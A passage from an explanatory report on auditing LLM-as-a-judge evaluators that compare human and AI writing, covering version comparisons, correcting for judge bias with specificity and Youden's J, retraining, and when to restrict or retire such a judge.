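An audit applies only to the version of the monitor and the writing models it tested. A newer or larger judge may be better, but its users can't assume so. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges on several datasets. The largest was more accurate than the smallest on a set of deliberately tricky pairs (68% versus 46%), but not on a broader set (77% versus 78%). Four successive releases of MiniMax showed no reliable improvement from one to the next.

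The fairest way to compare an old judge with a new one is to give both the same pairs and look at those on which their verdicts differ. If only the new judge is right on 30 pairs and only the old one is right on 12, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but a split of 22 to 20 easily could be. Testing with new writing models requires new AI texts and new expert ratings, as the literary imitations showed. A preliminary test such as StyloCheck can indicate that a detector depends on one feature, but it doesn't replace a test on new text.

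### Rescale, retrain, restrict or withdraw

Rescaling suits a monitor with a steady tilt and a strong signal. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction borrowed from medical screening. Applied to pairs of human and AI work, it estimates how often experts would prefer the AI version:

corrected share = (monitor's share of AI picks + specificity − 1) / J

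Specificity is the share of human-better pairs in which the monitor picks the human version, and J must be above zero. In the worked example, the corrected share is (0.75 + 0.30 − 1) / 0.11, or 45%, which matches the experts' figure because all the numbers came from the same pairs. If the monitor picks AI text 78% of the time in a new batch, up from 75%, the corrected share rises to 72%. A 3-point change in the monitor's rate therefore produces a 27-point change in the corrected share. With a J of 0.6, it would produce a change of only 5 points.

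The uncertainty grows in the same way. Even with an unlimited number of new pairs, the 95% interval around the 45% would cover almost everything from 0 to 100%, because 200 rated pairs are too few to estimate such a small J precisely. This monitor's results therefore aren't worth rescaling. The formula also corrects only the overall share and can't identify which verdicts were wrong.

When a monitor scores works one at a time, a correction estimated for one source can make the comparison with another source worse. Fiedler had the judge Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Correcting each model separately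 no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the interval was more than 100 points wide. Another method, which starts from the human-marked answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Human and AI work could differ in the same way, so an auditor should estimate J for each and avoid a shared correction if the two values clearly differ.

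*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that changing a language model's sampling temperature altered both its general bias and its ability to tell cases apart, so changing the temperature can't remove the bias without also affecting that ability.

Retraining makes sense when experts agree well with one another but the monitor doesn't detect what they see. Adding expert verdicts to a judge's prompt takes less work. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3 past comparisons on similar topics or with similar structure, along with research gaps taken from expert-written reviews. Qwen3's rank correlation with the experts' overall ranking rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

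That improvement doesn't prove that the human drafts are now ranked correctly. If a judge put the nine AI systems in the right order but ranked the human drafts sixth instead of first, the correlation would still be 0.82. After any retraining, the auditor should check the human–AI comparison separately, using pairs and writing models that weren't used in training. The training pairs should also include cases where the AI version is better, or the monitor may just learn to mark down AI style.

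Some monitors are useful for a narrower job. The uncorrected Qwen3 judge could help a developer rank AI systems that write literature reviews, but the developer shouldn't use it to compare those systems with human authors. BERTScore could help pick out recipe translations for an expert to check, but not choose between two good ones.

If a monitor has no signal on the work it has to judge, its owners should stop using it for that work, because rescaling the score or changing the threshold can't recover information the score doesn't contain. The same applies to a monitor with an inverted signal, unless the inversion holds for every writing model and type of text it will be used on, which was not true of AI-text detectors. The monitor in the worked example falls between these cases. Its tilt is reason enough to stop using it now to choose between human and AI work. Before paying to retrain it,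 its owners should rate about 260 more pairs to find out whether it has a signal worth keeping.
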